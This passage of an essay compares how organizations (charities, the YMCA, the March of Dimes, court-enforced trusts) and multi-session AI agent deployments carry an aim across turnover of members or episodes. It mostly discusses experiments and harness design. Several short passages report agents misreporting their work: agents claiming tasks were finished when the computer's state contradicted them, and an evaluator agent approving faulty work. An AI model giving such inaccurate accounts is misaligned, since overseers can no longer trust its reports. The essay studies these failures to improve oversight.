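- p₄ is the chance that a given fact changes in a given period.

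A member who disagrees with a settled code has a 1% chance of still disagreeing after two periods if p₁ is 0.9, and a 12% chance after twenty periods if p₁ is 0.1.

The code instead changes in response to the members whose beliefs match reality better than it does. On each point, k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code keeps its position with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ and otherwise adopts their majority view. For example, if five disagree and two agree, k is 3, and with p₂ = 0.5 the code keeps its position one time in eight.

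March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. With no turnover and a stable reality, the code and the members converged on the same beliefs, right or wrong, and then stopped changing. Those shared beliefs were more accurate when socialization was slow, because the code can improve only while some members' beliefs differ from it, and fast socialization soon removes those differences.

Turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge. When members learned slowly from the code, turnover also made the code worse after twenty periods, because people left before they had absorbed much. But when members learned quickly (p₁ = 0.9), moderate turnover improved the code. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong.

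Turnover helped more when the facts could change. March gave each fact a 2% chance of changing per period and set p₁ and p₂ at 0.5. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone agreed with it and nobody noticed that the facts had changed. When a tenth of the members left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the model and found that knowledge in a stable world was highest with about 1% turnover per period, or one replacement every two periods in an organization of 50 people. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. Too much turnover always did harm, but organizations that socialized newcomers quickly could tolerate much higher rates.

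In March's model, the members who change the code are those whose beliefs fit reality best, so the changes tend to be improvements. A purpose, unlike knowledge, has no facts to match, so whoever reaches a charity's board may change its aims in any direction. Rodan's results on promotion suggest how much it matters who makes the changes, even for knowledge. When seniority alone determined who could shape the code, the organization could not learn.

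March also notes that turnover contributes less to exploration if recruits already resemble the code. An organization that hires only believers will keep its aim better but may become worse at achieving it. It can reduce this risk by making its aim hard to change and its methods easy to change. For example, amending the charter could require outside approval, while the chief inspector could revise the manual without it.

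### A rough calculation

Simple arithmetic shows why a fixed statement of the aim is useful. The numbers are illustrative, and the example simplifies by treating a purpose as something people can keep or lose in part.

Suppose each handover keeps a share r of the purpose that members held before. After n handovers, rⁿ of the original purpose remains. If each handover keeps 90%, only about 35% remains after ten (0.9¹⁰).

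Now add a record that contains the whole purpose and never changes. Let x be the share that members hold before a handover. Afterward they hold rx, and 1 − rx is missing. If reading the record restores a share c of what is missing, the new share is

rx + c(1 − rx) = c + r(1 − c)x.

Retention settles at the level where a handover makes no difference. Setting the new share equal to x gives x(1 − r + cr) = c, so

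x = c/(1 − r + cr).

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the long-run level is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, and it stays there however many handovers follow. If one generation forgot the purpose entirely, the next would recover 50% of it from the record, and the one after that would have about 73%. Even a poorly read record helps, since c = 0.1 gives a long-run level of about 53%.

This depends on the record staying fixed. Suppose each generation, after reading the record, rewrites it to match its own understanding. The next generation can then recover only what the last one knew. After a handover, the recoverable part is x − rx, and the new share is

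rx + c(x − rx) = (r + c − cr)x.

With the same numbers, that is 0.95x. Retention now falls by 5% at every handover and never levels off.

| Handovers | No record | Fixed record | Record rewritten each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 91% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 91% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 91% | 8% |

The two kinds of record do equally well after one handover, so an organization could easily miss the difference. Gentler editing only delays the loss. If each generation moves the record a tenth of the way toward its own understanding, members retain about 40% after a hundred handovers, and the share keeps falling.

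Fixed and rewritten records differ most when nobody overlaps with a predecessor (r = 0), as when an AI episode begins with only its notes. If c = 0.5, each time newcomers take over, a fixed record restores half of the purpose, while a rewritten one loses half of what is left.

Members can change a standard without changing the charter. According to Levitt and March, researchers most commonly assume that an organization bases its targets on its past achievements or on the gap between those achievements and past targets. If the bridge charity aims each year to match its average number of repairs over the last five years, a few years of lazy work will lower the target, and the next inspectors can meet it while doing less.

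Real handovers are messier than this. People may distort a purpose as well as forget it, and a loss in one decade may make the next more likely. A fixed record also preserves its writers' mistakes, and c may fall as its language becomes dated. Still, the distinction between a record members consult and one they continually revise doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Whether carriers can work without interpreters

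One objection is that people may be carrying the aim after all, because a carrier such as a charter does nothing until people interpret it and act on it. According to AcaWiki's summary, Nelson and Winter themselves held that routines ultimately reside in the knowledge of individuals. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005) adds that carrying out a routine often takes effort, and that the people who do it can nearly always change it.

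Much of this is true. If nobody reads the record, c is 0 and the calculation goes back to rⁿ. Readers also disagree, so two boards could read the same charter and accounts and act quite differently. Levitt and March observe that groups with different targets may judge the same result differently, and that new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. Supporters of a failing policy often conclude that the organization should have pursued it harder, while opponents conclude that the policy was wrong.

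But premise 2 requires only that no continuing member be needed to hold the aim. People must still do the work, but anyone with suitable training can do it. Suppose a bridge charity and a lighthouse charity exchange their charters, manuals, budgets and pay scales, and both staffs have the engineering skills for either job. If the former lighthouse staff are maintaining bridges a year later, the records, procedures and incentives have determined the aim.

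A rule to repair unsafe piers is useful only to someone suitably trained to tell which piers are unsafe. The charity could write a second document to define "unsafe", but that would need interpretation too. At some point people have to rely on judgment they acquired elsewhere. Weber assumed this when he wrote that officials need thorough training in a specialty. The inspector may have learned what a dangerous crack looks like at an engineering school, in which case the charity depends partly on that school to pass on its purpose.

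That is a small difficulty for premise 2 when the outside training is common, as engineering is, but a real one when only the organization's own members understand what its records mean. "Keep this bridge open" would probably survive a complete change of staff, but "Run this school in the spirit of its founder" might not if everyone who knew what the founder meant by her letters had left, even with the letters still in the library.

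## How well purposes survive the replacement of members

Real organizations rarely lose everyone at once, so it is hard to know how much of an aim would remain after the last founder had gone. In the 1950s psychologists began to study this by giving a small group a task, replacing its members one at a time with strangers, and counting each replacement as a generation. A group of four loses its last founder at the fourth replacement, which can happen within an hour. In their review of this work, *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) compare the method to staff turnover in a business.

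### A false belief without its founders

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the method with an old illusion, in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift. People who judged alone said it moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell filled most of the places in each starting group with confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters and announced distances of about 15 or 16 inches. They then replaced the confederates one by one with people who knew nothing about the arrangement, and later replaced those people too.

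At first the newcomers went along with the confederates, but their estimates shrank as the replacements continued. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, a significant part of the exaggeration remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. During that time, people repeated a false belief that nobody in the room had started, and nobody paid them to do it. The groups then judged much as control groups did.

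The estimates also moved in a predictable direction, back toward what people would have said on their own. Each newcomer heard large numbers from the others but saw a light that seemed to move only a little, so each replacement brought the group's estimates down. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't keep an arbitrary custom going when it conflicts with what newcomers see for themselves.

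Frederic Bartlett had seen something similar in 1932, when he passed stories along chains of people who each retold them from memory. The stories became shorter and lost most of their details. His English participants also dropped supernatural events from other societies' folk tales or replaced them with more familiar ones. The retention formula treats a handover as forgetting, so it doesn't account for people filling the gaps with what they already believe. An aim that requires newcomers to do something they would not otherwise do probably erodes in the same way, and faster than an aim they find natural.

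### The same belief with an office attached

The sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the light experiment in 1977 to find out whether an organization would slow the loss. The Open University's free online course *Making decisions* describes her method. A participant sat in the dark with an "experienced" partner, actually a confederate, who always gave an estimate first. After 30 judgments, a new participant replaced the confederate, and the two participants started again. The new participant never met the confederate, so any exaggeration in that person's estimates had to come through the first participant.

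Zucker varied only what she told participants about their situation. Some heard nothing about an organization, so the confederate had only personal influence over them. Others heard that they and their partners belonged to the same organization. A third group also heard that the organization had an office called "light operator", whose holder pressed the button that started each trial. The confederate held this office first, followed by the first newcomer.

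She ran separate experiments on transmission, maintenance and resistance to change. For transmission, she measured how much of the exaggeration reached later newcomers. For maintenance, she brought participants back a week later and asked them to judge again. For resistance, she had another confederate try to talk participants out of the estimates they had learned. On all three measures, the exaggerated judgment persisted least under personal influence, more in an organization, and most where there was an office.

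The office's influence is surprising because pressing a button gives nobody a better view of the light. The title brought no extra pay, and nobody punished participants who disagreed. Participants apparently took an officeholder's estimate as a fact about the light, whereas they would have taken a stranger's as an opinion. Zucker (1987) later wrote that people experience an institutionalized practice as a rule or social fact outside themselves, and that the practice is part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. The office as Weber describes it, with duties that pass to a successor, has both features.

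*High-Fidelity Social Learning* reports similar evidence from a recent field experiment, in which a Chilean charity hired 400 workers to listen to recorded conversations between its fundraisers and pedestrians. The workers estimated how likely each fundraiser was to succeed, saw an average of other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. They were 17 percentage points more likely to move toward the average if it came from people at their own university or college than if no institution was named. Workers who copied the average exactly accounted for 13 of those points. An average from a prestigious institution had no significant effect.

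Both experiments suggest that belonging to an organization makes people copy more faithfully, but neither followed the copies for long. Zucker's chains were much shorter than those of Jacobs and Campbell, and her participants' estimates might also have drifted back to 4 inches after ten replacements. Her results show that an office slows the loss, but not that it stops it.

### Practices that pay

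*Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) studied choices that, unlike beliefs about a light, affected how much money participants earned. Groups of four students solved anagrams for money and had to agree on a color before each one. A red anagram paid each student 10 cents. A blue one paid each student 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member. Each session lasted 10 to 15 generations, and there were six sessions for each length of wait.

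An anagram took about a minute to solve, so in 12 minutes a group could solve about twelve red anagrams, earning each member 120 cents. With a one-minute wait, each blue anagram took two minutes, so the group had time for six.

| Wait after a blue anagram | All blue, 12 minutes | All red, 12 minutes | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 150 cents | 120 cents | Leaned weakly toward blue, with many swings |
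| 2 minutes | 100 cents | 120 cents | Mostly preferred red, but two sessions swung far back toward blue |
| 3 minutes | 75 cents | 120 cents | All strongly preferred red by the fourth generation |

The participants couldn't see this table. Some anagrams took several minutes, which hid the difference between the colors. The traditions were strongest where that difference was easiest to notice. Most sessions went through at least one early generation that chose only blue, because 25 cents looks better than 10. The tradition that lasted therefore often differed from the one the founders began with. In the three-minute sessions, later members dropped an attractive mistake and taught their successors to avoid it.

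Groups taught newcomers mostly by talking, and rarely just ordered them to choose a color. They began almost as soon as a newcomer sat down and continued at a steady rate throughout the session. Most of the instruction was accurate, but about 10% of the rules that newcomers heard in the two- and three-minute sessions were what the researchers called myths, compared with 4% in the one-minute sessions. For example, members might tell a newcomer that the wait was five minutes long. Such a myth exaggerates the case for red, and Baum and colleagues suspect that it helped get newcomers to agree quickly, though they didn't measure whether it did.

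The task gave the older members a reason to teach. All four had to agree before anyone could earn anything, so a newcomer who held out for blue cost the others money. Baum and colleagues expect less teaching where people can work alone. This matters for any organization that relies on colleagues to pass on its aim, since many employees lose nothing if a coworker misunderstands what the job is for.

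Newcomers in these groups always had someone to ask, so the experiment can't separate the effect of records from that of conversation. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher came closer to separating them in a 2003 experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten summarize. Successive pairs of players each had to pick one of two options without communicating. They earned something only if they picked the same one, and each option favored a different player. The pairs settled into conventions that lasted for long periods when each new pair received advice from the last on what to choose and why, but never settled when they saw only a history of earlier choices and payoffs.

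This counts against records that leave out the reasons, like the minutes with no explanation of the May inspection, but not against records in general, since advice can be written down.

### Why a purpose is more than a belief or a practice

The anagram groups aimed to earn money, but they didn't have to pass that aim on, because every student arrived with it and the experimenters mentioned the payments in their instructions. Similarly, in other experiments in the review, groups that built paper airplanes and spaghetti towers improved over the generations, but each newcomer learned from the experimenters what a good airplane or tower was. These groups inherited a way of reaching an aim they already had. In the light experiments, people inherited a number and had no outcome to reach.

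For a purpose to survive, newcomers also have to acquire the aim itself, or at least a reason to serve it. They have to notice when the work falls short and be willing to give up an inherited method that no longer gets results. Even a group that hands down its methods very well can be very bad at giving them up.

Two of Baum's pilot groups had fallen into choosing only blue anagrams, although a two-minute wait followed them. The experimenter eventually made them take some red ones, but most participants didn't notice that no wait followed, and both groups went straight back to blue. If their purpose was to choose blue, they passed the replacement-and-disturbance test very well, since new members had replaced the old ones and still returned to blue after an interruption. If their purpose was to earn money, they failed, because they had returned to a practice that was meant to earn money but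 earned them less.

Other practices persist with little practical benefit. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* reports an experiment in which costly and ineffective solutions persisted because people found their appearance appealing. In Baum's sessions, several groups began trying out letters with pencil and paper. This seldom made anyone faster, but the habit spread to newcomers and took a number of generations to die out.

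The groups with strong traditions had one habit that could have protected their aim. In 13 of the 72 generations with a three-minute wait, a group that preferred one color chose the other once, often to show the newcomer what happened. Baum and colleagues point out that this would also have revealed any change in the rules. If the experimenter had abolished the wait without telling anyone, a group that never chose blue would have kept choosing red and earned less than half of what it could have. Nobody tested this, but the point also applies to real offices, where a group that sometimes checks its method against the result can keep its purpose when circumstances change.

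Zucker's experiment now looks less encouraging, because the office that helped a false judgment survive also made it harder to correct. An organization needs its members to be this stubborn about its aim, but newcomers may learn to be just as stubborn about its rules.

### When the means become the aim

Sociologists call it **goal displacement** when a means replaces the aim it was adopted to serve. Robert Merton described it in a 1940 essay on how office work affects officials. An organization needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them for it. After enough years, they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where this defeats the rules' purpose.

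Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag. They enforced the residence rule but lost sight of its purpose, which was presumably to show that an applicant had become attached to the country.

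Robert Michels had found a larger version of the same thing in 1911, in the German Social Democratic Party. The party existed to transform society, which required members, newspapers, funds and paid officials. By Michels's time it had plenty of each, so the officials had something to lose. A general strike or an open fight with the state might have brought the revolution closer, but it might also have led the government to seize the funds and ban the party. Michels argued that leaders in this position grow cautious, and that the organization turns from a means into an end. He didn't think they were hypocrites, since they could sincerely believe that socialism needed a strong party and that a strong party needed to avoid this particular risk.

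An organization's purpose can change because officials protect a rule, as in Merton, or because leaders protect the organization, as in Michels. It can also change without either, if the organization depends on people who want something else from it.

### The YMCA

George Williams, a young draper's assistant, founded the Young Men's Christian Association in London in 1844 to bring the city's young men to Christianity. Americans soon copied it, and in 1869 their associations agreed to limit full membership to men from evangelical churches. Many branches built gymnasiums, partly to draw young men away from saloons and toward Bible classes. A century later, people went to the YMCA mainly to swim, exercise, take courses or rent a cheap room. Many of them were Catholics or Jews, and many were women.

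In a 1963 article, *From Evangelism to General Service*, Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton attributed much of this change to the YMCA's "enrollment economy", in which branches depended heavily on fees from the people who signed up for activities. A branch with a full swimming class and a poorly attended prayer meeting could afford another swimming instructor but had trouble paying for an evangelist. Branches were independent enough to follow local demand without asking anyone, and the businessmen on their boards liked programs that paid for themselves. The staff had no strong professional doctrine with which to resist, and the association's stated goals were broad enough to cover nearly anything that was good for young people.

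The YMCA gradually gave up evangelism without anyone having to decide to do so. Each new activity made sense as a way to reach more people, and each generation of staff joined a branch that was already a little less religious than the one its predecessors had joined. The YMCA's American mission statement still includes putting Christian principles into practice, so its official goal has survived largely intact even though its operative goal has changed almost completely.

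This case complicates the claim that incentives carry an aim. The incentives did pass on an aim, but it was to offer what people would pay for, and it prevailed over the charter whatever new staff believed. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* places Zald and Denton in the school of the sociologist Philip Selznick, who studied how organizations become infused with values, often quite different from their original purpose. A YMCA member in 1960, for example, could be deeply attached to the organization and have no interest in converting anyone.

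When an organization's original purpose does not survive, the change may well be for the better. Later members may have found something more useful to do, in which case "drift" is too negative a word. Goal drift is easier to identify in AI because researchers usually know which goal someone assigned.

### The March of Dimes

The March of Dimes lost its purpose by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt, whose legs were paralyzed by polio, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It collected small donations through about 3,000 local chapters, paid for patients' care, and funded the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955 scientists announced that the vaccine worked. Polio cases in the United States fell from almost 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,500 in 1961.

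The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. Many of the people he interviewed valued the organization not only for its fight against one disease, but also as something their town did together and did well. Sills expected the foundation to find another aim, a process he called **succession of goals**. In 1958 its leaders announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis as well. It later dropped arthritis, concentrated on birth defects, and in 2003 began a campaign against premature birth.

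A disturbance this severe can show whether an organization is pursuing its purpose or its own survival. An organization that existed only to defeat polio would have finished vaccinating people, looked after the remaining patients and closed. The foundation kept its chapters and its fundraising and gave them a new purpose. Its leaders could say they had always wanted to protect children from disease, and by that description their purpose never changed, but nobody would have predicted a campaign against premature birth from the name they chose in 1938.

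The case is weaker evidence about turnover than it seems. Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, led the foundation from the start and was still its president when he died in 1972. He directed the fight against polio and chose the aim that replaced it. The foundation therefore changed its purpose, and survived the change, while an important founder was still in charge. Founders can also abandon an aim, so a change of purpose is weak evidence that turnover caused it.

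Closing the foundation would probably have been wasteful, since it had thousands of practiced volunteers and a trusted name, and there were plenty of sick children to help. But people inside an organization nearly always have this reason to keep it open, whatever its original aim was, and the reason gets stronger as the organization gets better at its work.

### Purposes that outsiders enforce

O'Connor and his colleagues could largely choose their next aim themselves, but the trustees of a charitable trust usually can't. If they think the donor's purpose has failed, they have to ask a court to change it under a doctrine called **cy pres**, Norman French for "as near as possible". Traditionally, the doctrine applies only if the purpose has become impossible or impracticable to carry out and the donor had a general wish to do good that went beyond the exact plan. The court then directs the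 money to a purpose close to the original one.

In *Jackson v. Phillips*, an 1867 Massachusetts case, the court applied the doctrine to a purpose that had been achieved. Francis Jackson died in 1861 and left money to turn public opinion against slavery, which was illegal by the time the case ended. His trustees included the abolitionists Wendell Phillips and William Lloyd Garrison, who had known him well but couldn't agree on what to do next. The court directed the money to the education of former slaves. The polio foundation had also achieved its original aim, but in Jackson's case somebody outside the organization chose the new aim and had to explain why it was close to the old one.

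Courts can also refuse to change a gift's purpose. Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left her estate, mostly oil company stock worth about $10 million, to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in that county. Shell bought the company in 1979, which raised the gift's value to around $250 million. Marin was already one of the richest counties in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, thought the money would do far more good if it could spend some in the poorer counties nearby. In 1984 it asked a court for permission to do so under cy pres.

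The San Francisco Foundation's argument for spending money outside Marin was reasonable, since Buck had not foreseen anything like this sum and much needier people lived a few miles away. But the county opposed the change, and so did California's attorney general, whose job includes enforcing charitable trusts on the public's behalf. In 1986 the court refused to allow it, holding that spending the money in Marin was neither impossible nor impracticable, and that a more effective use elsewhere was not a sufficient reason to depart from the will. The foundation gave up its role, and a new Marin Community Foundation took over the money. Part of it went to institutions in the county whose work would benefit people elsewhere, including a center for research on aging.

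The case is good evidence of steering, even if the ruling, though legally correct, led to a poor use of $250 million. After Buck died, the people in charge of her money sincerely wanted to spend it differently and tried to, but other people brought it back to the purpose in her will. None of them needed to have known her or to care about her wishes. The county wanted the money, the attorney general had a duty to enforce the trust, and the judge had a rule to apply.

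City Bridge Foundation has a similar outside check. In 1995 it needed the Charity Commission's approval to add its second purpose, so its trustees could not simply follow popular demand as the YMCA's branches did. If nobody has both the power and a reason to object, a charter depends on the goodwill of the people it is meant to restrain.

### What premise 1 may claim

Premise 1 is that some organizations keep steering toward an aim even as all their members are replaced. The evidence supports this, but it also suggests that an organization's structure often outlives its original purpose. The YMCA kept its branches and the polio foundation kept its chapters, and both passed on their structure to new members more reliably than their purpose.

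An organization's age is therefore poor evidence that its purpose has lasted as long. Tolbert and Zucker (1994) give one reason in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, drawn from a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Departments, plans and procedures also signal to outsiders that an organization is modern and responsible. Donors and regulators may support it for having the right departments, without checking closely what those departments achieve. Its formal structure can then have little to do with its members' daily work. Some organizations survive this way for years despite poor results, and Marshall Meyer and Zucker called them "permanently failing".

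Tolbert and Zucker question this argument because they doubt that a structure counts as institutionalized if nobody acts on it. They prefer to treat institutionalization as a matter of degree, and the same approach suits purposes. For example, a charter that trustees read aloud once a year and then ignore has survived only as a text.

A single surviving purpose is weak evidence of how often purposes survive. Suppose, using invented figures, that founders set up 1,000 charities nine centuries ago, and each had a 0.5% chance every year of closing or losing its aim. About eleven would still be pursuing their original aims today (1,000 × 0.995⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 11), but half of the thousand would have failed within about 140 years. We would therefore expect to see a few very old charities even if most purposes ended fairly early.

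The purposes that lasted in these cases share several features. "Maintain this bridge" and "spend this money in Marin County" are narrow enough that an outsider can tell when the people in charge have stopped following them. Neither task can be finished, so success can't end it as it did for polio. Both came with property that funds the work whether or not the public likes it, while the YMCA needed people to keep signing up. In both cases, someone outside could also intervene. There are too few examples to tell which of these features matters most, or whether an organization could manage with only one.

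The court's role in the Buck case also affects premise 2, because the trust's records alone didn't preserve its purpose. The will mattered because judges and an attorney general were prepared to enforce it. Their offices also pass from one person to another, and they work from statutes and earlier cases, so no continuing member had to hold the aim. But an observer who looked only at the trust's files and staff would have missed much of what preserved the purpose.

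## What can carry an aim from one AI episode to the next

Beryl Buck's will continued to have an effect after her death because people in other offices read it and acted on it. Notes on a programmer's disk likewise have no effect until something starts a model, puts the notes in its context window and lets it act. The easiest way to find what carries an aim between episodes in an AI deployment is to follow one agent from one episode to the next.

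### Two mornings

Take the programmer whose agent checks each day whether the outside software libraries her program relies on are up to date. Suppose it finds on Tuesday that one of them no longer has a maintainer. Her program uses that library in 40 files, so replacing it will take longer than one session.

At nine o'clock the scheduling software starts a session with her saved instructions, which end with "keep the program working." The session reads a progress file, finds nothing unfinished, and runs the program's tests, which pass. Its permission mode lets it edit one folder and run tests, but not publish anything. It tries an automatic conversion tool, which breaks the login page, so it undoes the change and starts replacing the library by hand. It reaches the spending limit she set after finishing 14 files. Because it updated the progress file as it worked, its record now includes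 those 14 files, the failed conversion and the next step.

Nothing runs for almost a day. On Wednesday the scheduler starts another session with the same instructions. The new session has no memory of Tuesday, but it reads the progress file, reruns the tests and goes on to the fifteenth file without trying the conversion tool. By Friday the library is gone, although no single session did the whole job.

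The story is invented, but its mechanisms exist. Anthropic lets developers cap what an agent's loop may spend. According to Anthropic's documentation, its memory tool automatically adds an instruction to look for earlier progress first and to assume that the context window might be reset at any moment. Most of these mechanisms have a counterpart in an office.

| Part of the deployment | Nearest counterpart | Where the match is poor |
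|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions | Charter (record) | The programmer can change them in a minute without anyone's approval |
| Progress file and history of code changes | Minutes and handover notes (record) | The newcomer usually has no colleague to ask |
| Routine of reading notes and running tests | Inspection procedure | Good match |
| Permission mode | Limited powers of an office (procedure) | An official can overstep, while software can block the act |
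| Spending limit | Budget (incentive) | It stops the work but rewards nobody |
| Ratings that decide which agents stay in use | Promotion (incentive) | They take effect after the episode has ended |
| Scheduler | None | It starts the worker as well as the work |
| Model weights | None, or partly an engineering school | Every newcomer has the same training and temperament |

An inspector whom a bridge charity forgets to call in may telephone to ask why, but when a scheduler fails, there may be no agent running to notice. *Agents of Chaos* describes this problem in six agents that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran in February 2026 on OpenClaw, the scaffold of text files and half-hourly prompts described earlier. Scheduled jobs often failed until a software upgrade on February 10, and a person often had to notice and restart them.

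The weights also help carry the aim from one session to the next. The notes could say "Keep the program working" without explaining what counts as working, because both sessions interpreted the instruction using the same training. Only a change of model, which a later section discusses, can show how much of the aim the notes carry by themselves.

### Handoffs between coding sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published by Justin Young in November 2025, compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Young's team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with only a broad request, such as to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website. Claude failed in two ways. In early sessions, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess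 what it had been doing. Later in a project, it would see that much of the site existed and declare the job done.

The second failure is losing the aim. A new session can see from finished code what earlier sessions built, but not what they had left to build, so if it infers the aim from the state of the work, it will probably aim too low.

Young solved this by giving the first session a different job from the others. It set up a progress file and a list of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marked every feature as failing. Each later session was told to make some progress, leave the code in good order and write down what it had done. According to a third-party summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, each session read the notes and recent history, picked one failing feature, and checked that the site still worked before starting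 on that feature. The engineers kept the list in a rigid data format because models were less likely to overwrite it by accident than they were to overwrite ordinary text.

This arrangement combines the two kinds of record in the retention calculation. Sessions keep rewriting the progress file, but they should change only the pass marks on the feature list. A fixed record helps most when an episode begins with none of its predecessor's memories, as an AI episode does. But a model wrote the list by expanding the user's one-line request, and the list preserves any misreading it contains. Prithvi Rajasekaran, another engineer at Anthropic, worried that this kind of early mistake would spread through everything built on it, so in a later system he told the planning agent to describe the product and leave out technical detail.

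Notes also need to include failures. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) calls failed approaches the most important part of a progress file, because later sessions otherwise try the same dead ends again. The old bridge board's minutes left a similar gap by giving the month of the inspection but not the reason for it.

The same guide describes two long projects. In one, about 2,000 sessions, many of them in parallel, built a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that could compile the Linux kernel. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing software that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. People restarted it several times. It compared its results with those of an established program and corrected errors until the two agreed to within one percent. Both projects are good examples of steering toward an outcome over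 many episodes, because the work met obstacles and then returned to a stated criterion. Neither project included a comparison run without notes, so we can't tell how much the notes contributed.

Rajasekaran also separated the agent that built an application from the agent that judged it. Before each stage, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application, and the stage failed if any score fell below a fixed threshold. At first the evaluator would find a real fault, reason that it didn't matter, and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, found where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions several times, so the procedure held the work to a standard that was largely his own.

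In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full system built one whose games he could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much. When Opus 4.6 came out, he found he could drop the stages and have the evaluator inspect only at the end. A better model can evidently do without some carriers, partly because it can work coherently on a task for longer before a handoff is needed.

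Even the scaffold, the software that runs the model, can be replaced during a job. Anthropic's hosted service stores a complete log of the job separately from the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. The equivalent in an office would be losing the manager and the inspector at the same time, partway through an inspection, and having people new to the case finish it from the files.

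### One model, several agents

The six OpenClaw agents show how much of an agent's behavior files can determine. Four of them, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Any differences between Ash and Jarvis therefore had to come from outside the weights, from their accounts, their conversations and the files that recorded each agent's character, instructions and memories. Shapira and colleagues let the agents edit all their files, including their own instructions, so an agent could change these records in any episode.

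These files gave the agents a place to store an aim, but the agents seldom used them to pursue anything for long. An agent with a large task could have listed the steps in the file that the scaffold prompted it to follow every 30 minutes, which would have given it 48 chances a day to continue. These prompts arrived in its main session, so not all of them started a new episode. The agents rarely used the file this way, even when told to work autonomously, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

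An instruction that carries an aim from one episode to the next also needs a stopping condition. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered because its instruction had no such condition. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually told it to answer only unread messages. This moved the record of finished work from the agent's notes to the mailbox, which automatically marked messages as read as the agent handled them.

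A record that depends on an agent's own report is less safe. In several of the study's cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer contradicted them. If such a report goes into the log, the agent in the next session will probably accept it and move on. Running the tests before starting new work, as Young's sessions did, is a partial defense.

Developers can also prevent agents from changing the main record. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory that several agents share, some of which may be read-only. An audit log records which session wrote each entry, and developers can restore earlier versions. This arrangement is close to a charter that trustees can't amend without outside approval.

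### Rules that the software enforces

A file works only if the model follows it. Du and colleagues built Relic to test what happens when software also enforces the rules. Suppose one coding agent changes an interface that another agent's code uses, the code breaks, and the two agree that somebody must review such changes. A new agent that replaces one of them starts with no information about the agreement.

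In Relic, an agent that repeatedly encounters the same problem can propose a rule and cite the evidence it has seen. The software checks that the rule concerns actions it can recognize. To be adopted, the rule needs at least two supporters, two different approvers and three time steps for review, although the software can supply missing approvals once a proposal has waited 24 steps. The software then turns the adopted rule into a trigger, a responsible role, a list of required evidence and a consequence. Agents can later amend the rule or retire it.

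An adopted rule affects the work in two ways. First, it changes what agents are likely to do next. The software gives each available action a a score u, which is a weighted sum of 32 features, such as urgency and fit with the agent's role, plus some adjustments. Apart from a small random term, it chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(u(a)/0.6) / Σ e^(u(b)/0.6),

where the sum covers every available action b. The risk of violating a rule has a base weight of −0.40. If that feature rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, the odds of choosing the action over any alternative are multiplied by e^(−0.4/0.6), which roughly halves them. The language model takes no part in this routine choice. It writes the code or message once the software has picked the action.

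Second, the software can block an action. In one run that Du and colleagues traced, an agent proposed at step 12 that nobody should merge a change to a shared interface until a review had matched it to the written specification and the tests had passed. The team adopted the rule at step 21, and the software first enforced it at step 26. By step 336, the software had enforced the rule 211 times on 12 proposed changes, 11 of which the team eventually merged. A similar team without the rule process accepted 168 pieces of code, compared with 118 for the team with it, but merged only 2 proposed changes into the shared product, compared with 76.

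That was one selected run. In the main study's 360 runs, three models each attempted ten software projects three times under each of four conditions. The strictest measure was the share of "contracts", or groups of related tests, in which the finished product passed every test.

| Condition | Contracts passed completely | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with shared work and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
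| Eight agents whose actions the software helps to choose | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with the rule process (Relic) | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

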